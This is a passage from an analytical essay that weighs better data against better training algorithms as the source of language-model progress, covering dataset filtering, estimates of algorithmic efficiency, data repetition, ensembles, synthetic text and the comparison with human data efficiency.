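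The 88% is also an average over the whole grid, with one run per combination, while the joint multiplier depends only on the oldest and newest pairs. Patel and Han don't explain the shortfall, so it isn't clear which of these matters more. Gundlach and colleagues also found a shortfall when they combined improvements whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7x and measured a total gain of 7.9x.

Because of the shortfall, the share of the gain credited to data depends on which change is counted first. Suppose both single gains start from the 2019 pair. Changing the dataset first gives a 12.0x gain and leaves 1.25x for the recipe, whereas changing the recipe first gives 3.7x and leaves about 4x for the dataset. On a log scale, which suits gains that multiply, the dataset's share of the total is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. The dataset contributes more than the recipe in both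 cases, but "mostly data" is a much safer description of the first than of the second.

### What the experiment leaves out

A budget of 10^19 FLOP is tiny compared with GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates was about two million times as large. At 20 tokens per parameter, this budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains more tokens than that, so the larger size of the later datasets hardly mattered. The 12.0x gain therefore came mainly from more useful text.

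Patel and Han suspect that this gain shrinks with scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on junk, while a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run would have to repeat it many times.

The recipe gain may well grow with scale. Some of the changes in OLMo 2, such as extra normalisation layers, keep large training runs stable but bring little benefit to a small model that was already stable. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was making it possible to use more compute, which their multipliers barely reflect. They also left out tokenizer improvements, and their measure doesn't count changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.

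The choice of test matters too. The Pile, which added patents, court opinions, scientific papers and code to web text, did worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. This doesn't surprise Patel and Han, because OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose and patents probably don't help much with those. A coding test could easily rank the datasets differently. The recipe multipliers are also more uncertain than their error bars suggest, since the results are sensitive to learning rates and other settings that nobody could tune exhaustively.

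Finally, most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment included no new synthetic text or expert-written examples, although developers now spend heavily on both, so it may understate data's contribution to frontier models. It also did not cover gains from reinforcement learning.

### How filtering improves a dataset

Filtering starts with a program that extracts the main text from raw web pages and discards menus, advertisements and layout code. Other programs remove unwanted languages, near-duplicate pages and pages that break simple rules, such as those where most lines are only a few words long. The remaining text is readable but still contains a lot of product listings and empty marketing copy, so the developer trains a classifier to score each page and keeps the pages that score above a threshold.

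FineWeb-Edu, which Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2024, is a well-documented case of improved data. They began with FineWeb, a cleaned dataset of about 15 trillion tokens, and had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate roughly 460,000 of its pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings, ran it over the whole dataset and dropped every page that scored below 3, which left about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for models trained on the same amount of text from FineWeb.

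Both runs used the same learning algorithm. Each training step adjusts the parameters to predict the text the model is given, and the filtered run did better because fewer of its steps went to text that is useless for answering questions. The gain also depends on the filter matching the test. Educational pages resemble the sources of exam questions, so selecting them is a milder version of the exam preparation that Millidge describes.

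Larger experiments suggest that such gains don't vanish quickly with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Its creators claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Filtering can evidently improve efficiency severalfold at a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget, though this is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger again.

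### Estimates from models already released

Other researchers have estimated progress from published results instead of training new models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to these results, modified so that each parameter and each training token counts for more every year, at a constant rate of growth. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is an almost threefold reduction each year.

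Compute and calendar time rose together, so it's hard to tell which of them improved the results. The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that relaxing this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, which he calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". When his team tried to divide the gain, they attributed most of it to better use of tokens rather than parameters, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that.

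In December 2025 came a revised estimate based on benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed

score = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

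This number depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. If extra compute seems to improve models only a little, more of the improvement has to be attributed to b. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that gains are the same at every scale, since they lacked the data to test this. And because b covers algorithms and data together, even a precise estimate would not show which of them improved.

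Most other published estimates are also several times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.22x, but that figure comes from the falling price of running open models, not the cost of training them. Ho's best guess, including later stages of training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He doubts that algorithms alone explain this. At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs don't look that different.

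### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs to try to explain the efficiency gains. The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10x on small models. The total was still under 100x after they added generous allowances for improvements they had not tested.

Their explanation is that a few changes become more valuable as compute grows. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, which a small model can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352x gain from the switch to Transformers. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and tokens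 multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. On a log scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla change account for 88% of the total gain.

On this account, a developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else would still have appeared to make algorithmic progress every year by building larger models. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at 2x, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

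Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so extending the trend to 10^23 is a very ambitious extrapolation. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, which would shrink the gap. I trust the direction of the result more than the 352x figure.

A large improvement in learning around 2017, whose benefits grew with training budgets, fits reasonably well with Patel and Han's results. They started in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, and found small improvements in recipes and larger ones in data.

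### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by combining estimates for known techniques. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised February 2026), he estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer and its proper settings, have improved efficiency by less than 10x. He allows 2x to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5x for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2x for newer tricks. Multiplying the high-end figures gives 9x, or somewhat over 30% a year. He leaves out methods that made long contexts practical, which he considers important but can't quantify.

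He checks this against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, which is about $43,000. Training nanochat costs $73. That is a fall of about 600x in seven years, and Byrnes suggests it might break down as

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 6, since computing power per dollar has grown about 30% a year, which compounds to roughly 6x over seven years. Better learning algorithms contribute a factor of 5, software that uses the chips more fully 2.5, and better data 8. The factor for data is plausible because Nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu. Without the hardware gains, the fall in cost is 100x. On a log scale, data accounts for about 45% of that fall and learning algorithms for 35%.

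However, only the total and the hardware factor rest on evidence. Byrnes offers the other factors as an example of a split that would fit, and says he didn't check it in detail. The software factor could well be smaller. An earlier version of the essay put software improvements at up to 20x, and a commenter objected that large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed from 2019 to 2025, a range of less than 2x. If the software factor for nanochat were 1.5 instead of 2.5, data and learning algorithms would together have to account for 67x, and the cost comparison wouldn't show how to divide that between them.

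Byrnes's estimate also conflicts with Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic improvement had reached about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company adds so many chips that they run at 40% of their peak speed instead of 60%, and its engineers then bring them back to 60%. The engineers may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, while an outsider sees only more compute. Amodei knows far more about frontier training than Byrnes, who admits he has no experience of it, but the low estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Patel and Han make it hard to attribute 4x a year to the learning algorithm alone.

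Another commenter questions the distinction between data and learning method. When AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games against itself, most people credited the algorithm, yet the algorithm worked by producing better training data. Synthetic text and successful rollouts in RLVR are likewise training data produced by an algorithm. The distinction is reasonably clear for filtered web pages but not for much of what developers have done since 2024, so a precise percentage split between the two would be somewhat arbitrary.

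### Successive models train on more tokens

If models had become much better learners, developers could have trained them on less data. Instead, developers of open models have reported training on more data over time.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: 2 trillion tokens | Llama 3: 15 trillion | 7.5x |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5: 18 trillion | Qwen3: 36 trillion | 2x |
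| DeepSeek | V3: 14.8 trillion | V4-Pro: 32 trillion | 2.2x |

The Qwen3 figure agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters. Dividing that compute by six times the active parameters gives 36 trillion tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models in general.

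The later models are also much more capable, so these counts do not rule out an improvement in learning. Developers may have used any such improvement to make models more capable rather than to train on less data. Comparing models with similar performance is more informative. Llama 3 8B scores about 67% on MMLU, nearly the same as Chinchilla, and took a similar amount of training compute, but it has about a ninth of the parameters and trained on almost 11 times as many tokens. Because Meta was trying to reduce running costs, this doesn't show how few tokens would have been enough, but any improvement in learning was clearly not used to reduce the amount of training text.

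### What the short lag of open models shows

Patel's other evidence for the data view is how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. He cites a four-month lag, which Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* by averaging the gap since January 2026. This lag is equivalent to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous measurement, in October 2025, found a lag of three months.

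Open developers manage this with much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute (the figure for GPT-5 is speculative). It seems unlikely that anyone invented a learning algorithm 11 times as efficient in that time. Training on stronger models' answers could produce such a jump, as Patel's explanation predicts.

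But his inference holds only if rivals can't obtain better training methods as easily as better data. Rivals can learn about methods without studying a model's answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, publish detailed accounts of their own architectures and optimisers, researchers change employers, and several teams may find the same improvement independently. A short lag would therefore be normal even if better training methods drove most of the progress. The lag shows that whatever drove the progress spreads quickly, which is true of methods as well as data.

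The size of the lag is also uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag might really be seven or eight months. The discrepancy could be a sign of targeted data, since models trained on material resembling well-known tests would look best on those tests. Some of it may instead arise because people often run open models through outside providers that serve degraded versions. But open models are catching up on practical work too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

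### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious next step is to repeat Patel and Han's comparison with more compute. Instead of all 49 combinations, it would be enough to test the oldest and newest recipes on three datasets: OpenWebText, a random 9-billion-token sample of a 2025 dataset, and the full 2025 dataset. At 10^22 FLOP, the best model size is about 9 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, so training on OpenWebText would mean repeating it about 20 times. Comparing OpenWebText with the equal-sized sample would isolate the effect of text quality, and comparing the sample with the full dataset would isolate the effect of quantity.

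Running each of the six combinations three times makes 18 runs. At 40% of peak speed and about $3 per hour for an H100 chip, the price used in nanochat's $73 figure, a run at 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $21,000 and the whole set about $380,000. Matching runs at 10^20 and 10^21 would add about a tenth. Tuning the settings separately for each recipe could double the total, but without it the recipe multipliers would remain as doubtful as they are now. The models should be tested on code, mathematics and private questions as well as easy multiple choice, and their loss should be measured on fixed held-out text that resembles none of the datasets.

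The trend across budgets would matter more than any single number. If the data multiplier fell towards 2x or 3x as budgets rose, and the recipe multiplier overtook it, Patel and Han's result would be specific to small models, and better learning would explain most of the progress at the frontier. If the data multiplier were still well above the recipe multiplier at 10^22 FLOP on all the tests, that would be strong evidence that pretraining improved mainly because of better data.

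Testing Patel's explanation of the open-model lag would require two more runs, in which a developer trains the same open model with and without text generated by stronger closed models. A fair comparison would add the compute used to generate that text to the open model's total. Otherwise, a model trained on the output of a compute-intensive model will appear to learn remarkably efficiently.

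## Can computing power make up for scarce data?

A developer with spare chips but no more good text can train on the same text again, train several models and combine their predictions, have a model write more text, or start training with artificial sequences that contain no language. Each method uses compute to replace some of what fresh text would have provided. In small experiments that train models from scratch, the data savings range from none to a factor of ten, and the amount of extra compute varies far more.

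### What a repeated token is worth

One pass over a text leaves much of it unlearned because each update changes the model's parameters only slightly. A second pass can therefore teach the model nearly as much as new text would. After many passes, the model can predict the training text from memory, and further updates mostly store the text's exact wording. The loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on unseen text levels off and eventually rises, which researchers call overfitting.

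Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, put a number on these diminishing returns by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which leads to

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D' is the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would have had the same effect. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the best fit was about 15.39. Four epochs mean three repeats, so the effective data is

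U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))) = 3.73 U

For 40 epochs, the same calculation gives 15.2 U, about four times the effective data of the four-epoch run with ten times the compute. Effective data could not exceed 16.4 U, however many times the data were repeated.

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. But a small difference in loss can correspond to a larger difference in data. The loss formula that Muennighoff and colleagues use for this text implies that one epoch on about 147 billion tokens would have matched the loss of the four-epoch run. Each repeated token was therefore worth roughly three-quarters of a fresh one.

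Their formula can't show repetition doing harm, because effective data never falls as repeats increase. They saw loss rise in some long runs, but they left most of those runs out of the fit and expected better regularisation (anything that discourages a model from memorising) to prevent the problem. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

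Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated text directly, by training models on several amounts of fresh text and estimating how many fresh tokens it took to match each run with repeats. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five epochs when the whole run had up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300 tokens per parameter.

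When the amount of text is fixed, larger models reach their best result after fewer passes over it. On 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best after about four. Repeating text led to a higher loss than using fresh text with the same compute, and the difference grew almost in proportion to R × N/U, the number of repeats times the number of parameters per unique token. Lovelace and colleagues add a similar penalty to the Chinchilla formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). Code is more predictable than prose, and the same number of passes over it did more damage.

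### Making each pass different

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, so their epoch limits depend on the training setup as well as the text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) also used 1 billion unique tokens, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 epochs.

Most of the improvement came from smaller batches. A batch is the text that a model processes before each update. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the best update, and Min suggests that this noise makes memorising harder. Repacking, which joins the documents into new training sequences on every pass, added a small gain. So did using one table of numbers to represent tokens at the input and the output, with weight decay on that table.

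| Training set-up | Lowest held-out loss | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per batch | 3.124 | 8 |
| 64 sequences per batch | 2.977 | 20 |
| 64 per batch, with repacking | 2.971 | 24 |
| 64 per batch, with repacking and the shared table | 2.946 | 32 |

The last set-up uses four times as much compute as the first. It also needs 32 times as many updates, which have to happen one after another, and this limits how much extra chips can shorten the run.

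Chai and Xiong split words into tokens at different, randomly chosen places on each training pass (epoch). This made results slightly worse at up to four epochs but much better at 16. The rise in loss between four and 16 epochs shrank from 0.218 to 0.054 bits per byte.

Diffusion language models vary the prediction task each time they pass over a text. An ordinary, or autoregressive, model always predicts the next token, so every pass repeats the same prediction tasks. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and each pass hides different ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two using the effective-data formula and finds that diffusion models do better when text is scarce. The paper appeared two months before Kim and colleagues showed how much ordinary models gain from stronger regularisation, so the advantage may be smaller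 against a well-tuned ordinary model.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low a model's loss could go if it were trained on a fixed pool of text with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was about 3.75.

Much stronger weight decay prevented this. Because weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each update, patterns that rarely recur in the text lose their influence. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% of a parameter per update. A parameter that nothing reinforces still has about 90% of its value after 1,000 updates. Kim and colleagues used 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength, for their largest models, and at that setting only 4% would remain. With the learning rate and the number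 of epochs also retuned, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.47 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and no model, however large, would get below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues compare training recipes by limits like this 3.43 because the recipes' ranking can change with model size. A developer with unlimited compute would choose the recipe with the lowest limit, even if it does worse on small models. The drawback is that nobody has trained a model at the limit, so the researchers have to estimate it by extending a curve fitted to a few runs.

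Ensembling reached a lower loss limit. An ensemble is a set of models that train separately on the same text and then average their predictions (strictly, the logarithms of their probabilities). Some of each model's errors come from accidents of training, such as the order of the text and the random starting values. These errors partly cancel in the average, and in the experiments the excess loss fell roughly as 1/K for K models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. The best ensembles used half the weight decay and twice the epochs that worked best for a single model, so each member overfitted more. This probably did little harm because the members overfitted in different ways.

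Kim and colleagues got their headline loss of 3.17 by extrapolating first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that loss. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model trained for 16 epochs, as their rule of thumb implies, that ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, around 11,000 times the compute of a single Chinchilla-style pass over the same 200 million tokens.

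*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest run by qlabs.sh, makes the largest claim for models trained from scratch. Entrants try to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute or time. *NanoGPT Slowrun* reports that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, performs as well as a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. The tenfold figure is qlabs.sh's own and depends on how well it tuned the standard model. Min's results show that batch size alone can change a baseline considerably.

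Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute through distillation. They had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the compute to run. Training the eight models and generating their text still takes extra compute, but only once.

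### Having a model write more text

Another way to use compute is to have a model rewrite the available documents, for instance as questions and answers or as tables. A rewritten page shows the same facts in different words, so the student model can't lower its loss just by memorising the original wording. The bootstrapped method that Knoche recommends is meant to add more variety by generating new documents related to the originals.

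Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared rewriting with plain repetition on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They changed the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula to

B/(D + η × S)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens and S is the number of repeated or rewritten ones. The token effectiveness η is the average value of a repeated or rewritten token relative to a fresh one. It starts at 1 and falls as S grows, so the extra tokens can never contribute more than a certain multiple of D. Unlike the constant of 15.39, this multiple depends on the model. With the fitted constants and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, it works out as follows.

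| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that rewriting can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 × D | 18 × D |
| 600 million | 4 × D | 0.7 × D |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 × D | 0.03 × D |

According to this fit, rewriting is the better choice only for very small models. This may be because the rewriter is fairly weak, with 1.7 billion parameters. A small model can learn a lot from the rewriter's simple text, while a larger one soon has nothing left to learn from it.

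Qin and colleagues leave the rewriter's compute out of their totals. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.4 billion for this rewriter, while training a 600-million-parameter student on that token takes about 3.6 billion. Rewriting therefore roughly doubles the compute needed for each added token, and processing the original page adds more. The rewriter was also trained on trillions of tokens, so part of the apparent saving in data comes from the data used to train it.

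Better generated text may allow much larger gains. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the SynPro method generated text from a limited corpus. This text gave 3.7 times the effective tokens of plain repetition for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 3.4 times for a 2-billion-parameter model. The larger model also scored higher than one trained on entirely unique text. That comparison used question sets on science and common sense, so the generated text may have helped partly by resembling test material, as Millidge's exam-preparation argument suggests.

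Qin and colleagues find that repeated text loses value faster when a model has more training text for its size, while Chai and Xiong find the reverse. The answer matters because developers now train small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method of working backwards from a fitted loss formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fit becomes a large error in effective tokens. When Chai and Xiong applied that method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. I find their direct measurements more convincing, although they trained without weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned.

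### Model collapse

Generated text can also make models worse. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, later models gradually lose the rarer parts of the language, a problem researchers call model collapse. If a phrase appears on average once in a training set, a new sample of the same size has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained without it can't pass it on. Each model also adds its own errors, which the next model learns as if they were genuine text.

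Ilia Shumailov and colleagues documented this decline in 2024. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stays limited when developers add generated text to the original text instead of replacing the original.

The distillation experiments support that finding. Kim and colleagues generated text with a single 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The student clearly outperformed its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit, though it had no new source of information. The student may learn some patterns directly from the original text and others from the teacher, so that it behaves like a small ensemble. Model collapse is therefore a risk of using generated text carelessly, and developers can largely avoid it by keeping the original text. The risk is harder to manage in text scraped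 from the web, where nobody knows for certain which pages a model wrote.

### Training first on artificial sequences

A program can generate as many artificial sequences as anyone wants, so using them for part of training would make that part independent of human text. Lee and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, grids of cells that all change at each step according to the same rule. They started from random grids, used small random neural networks as the rules, and kept the most complex results, as measured by a file compressor. To predict a grid's next steps, a model has to work out the hidden rule from earlier ones. They hoped this practice would carry over to language. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 164 million tokens of automata and then on ordinary text, ended with 5.7% lower perplexity than a model that skipped the automata. Perplexity is e raised to the power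 of the loss, so its loss was about 0.06 lower.

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and got a 5.4% improvement. Then they changed only the scale of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training, from 1 to 0.02. The model without automata improved by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata vanished. Most of the original gain had apparently come from making up for poorly scaled starting values.

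Stern and colleagues also tested whether artificial sequences are a good use of compute. With 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, repeating the text gave a lower loss than spending any share of the budget on automata, nested brackets or made-up definitions. However, at the model sizes they used, that budget allows only about three passes over the text, and early repeats are nearly as good as fresh text. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after 30 passes, when repetition helps much less.

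When the artificial training was added to the usual budget instead of replacing part of it, it did help at 50 million and 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion. The models began to forget the artificial sequences as soon as training switched to language. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the loss on real text. Stern and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamaguchi and colleagues that reports gains at larger scales on some benchmarks, though not in loss. For now, artificial sequences look like the weakest substitute.

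### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues tested pools of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion are 20,000 times the largest of these. Their fitted curves predict that the fivefold saving will last at any scale, but the prediction depends on very small differences. At 200 million tokens, the best recipe's limit is 0.58 below the ordinary recipe's loss. With the exponent of about 0.235 that they report, the gap at 10 trillion tokens would be

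0.58 × (200 million / 10 trillion)^0.235 = 0.046

The predicted gap in loss would still be worth five times the data, because loss falls so slowly at that scale. But each curve has a floor that loss can't go below, however much data is used, and the fitted floors range from 1.89 to 1.96 across the recipes. That range is wider than the predicted gap, so we can't tell from the fits whether any saving in data would remain.

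Copying the recipe exactly at that scale would take far too much computing power. Each model in the best ensemble had seven parameters per unique token. For 10 trillion tokens, that would mean five models with 70 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 epochs would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The published formulas also give very different results when extended this far. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, repetition could add the equivalent of 15 more passes of fresh data under the 2023 formula, but only about a quarter of a pass under the formula from Qin and colleagues. In Min's fit, the loss keeps falling until about epoch 214, though Min presents that number as an illustration, not a forecast. Training for 214 epochs would take about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 45 times the GPT-4 estimate. A large developer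 might manage that, but the greater obstacle is that training would require about 340 million sequential updates. Min estimates these would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips.

For frontier models, it seems reasonable to expect extra compute to make the best text worth two or three times as much. Direct measurements consistently show that a second pass over the same text is worth nearly as much as fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes on a model of 8.7 billion parameters, far larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained. There is much less evidence for a factor of five or ten.

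The small experiments apply more directly to subjects and languages with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that 100 million tokens is about what remains of one large web collection after filtering for Basque or Punjabi. Kim and colleagues tested a similar case in mathematics by further training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of the gain came from using a smaller batch. That change alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use it.

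A much larger experiment could show whether the savings persist at scale. It would use 200 billion unique tokens, more than 100 times the largest pool in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and models with 20 billion parameters, a size that developers can afford to run. A team would train five such models for 16 epochs with strong weight decay, then distil them into one student of the same size. For comparison, it would train ordinary models for four epochs on 200 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion unique tokens from the same source. The experiment would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, including generating the text. At the chip price used for nanochat, it would cost around $6 million before any tuning.

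If the student matched the ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the fivefold saving would have held with a hundred times as much data. If it did no better than the model trained on 400 billion, the extra compute would have been worth at most a doubling of the data, and developers would still need new text or a better way to learn from it.

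## Why people learn from far less data than language models

A fivefold saving is small next to the difference between a language model and a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, by age 18 that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens (at three quarters of a word per token, it would be 280 million). He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That is true only at the top of his range, because a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens are 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and 100 trillion are 500,000 times as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion training tokens are 160,000 times as many.

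*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range instead. Its upper bound is reading plus about a million heard words a month, which is almost exactly Patel's rate. Children who grow up around little talk may hear only a tenth as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on the equivalent of about 24 trillion words, which compares with Frank's figures as follows.

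| Person | Words heard or read | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 60,000 |
| 5-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 400,000 |
| 20-year-old, lower bound | 30 million | 800,000 |
| 5-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | 4 million |

Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude because he compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla. He points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

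The ratios between these totals overstate the difference in learning ability, because a frontier model trains on dozens of languages, case law, chemistry papers and an enormous amount of code, and no adult knows all of that. The size of the overstatement is unknown, since nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to learn only what one adult knows.

### Evolution and the size of the genome

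Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Frank cites theories in which infants start with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with wiring that lets them acquire it quickly. If these theories are right, pretraining has to provide what infants get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood, which is roughly Amodei's position.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold that much knowledge. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters have only four possible values each, so they fit in 750 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, over 130,000 times the size of the genome. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a finished set of parameters.

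The genome could still have passed on a very good way of learning. The code that defines a language model's architecture, loss and optimiser takes up far less than the genome's 750 megabytes, and Patel himself thinks evolution probably found the right loss functions and training settings for the brain. Compact rules can also build useful wiring without listing every connection. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. The genome argument rules out inheriting large amounts of knowledge, but if people inherit a better learning method, the gap in data efficiency is more real, because current models lack that method.

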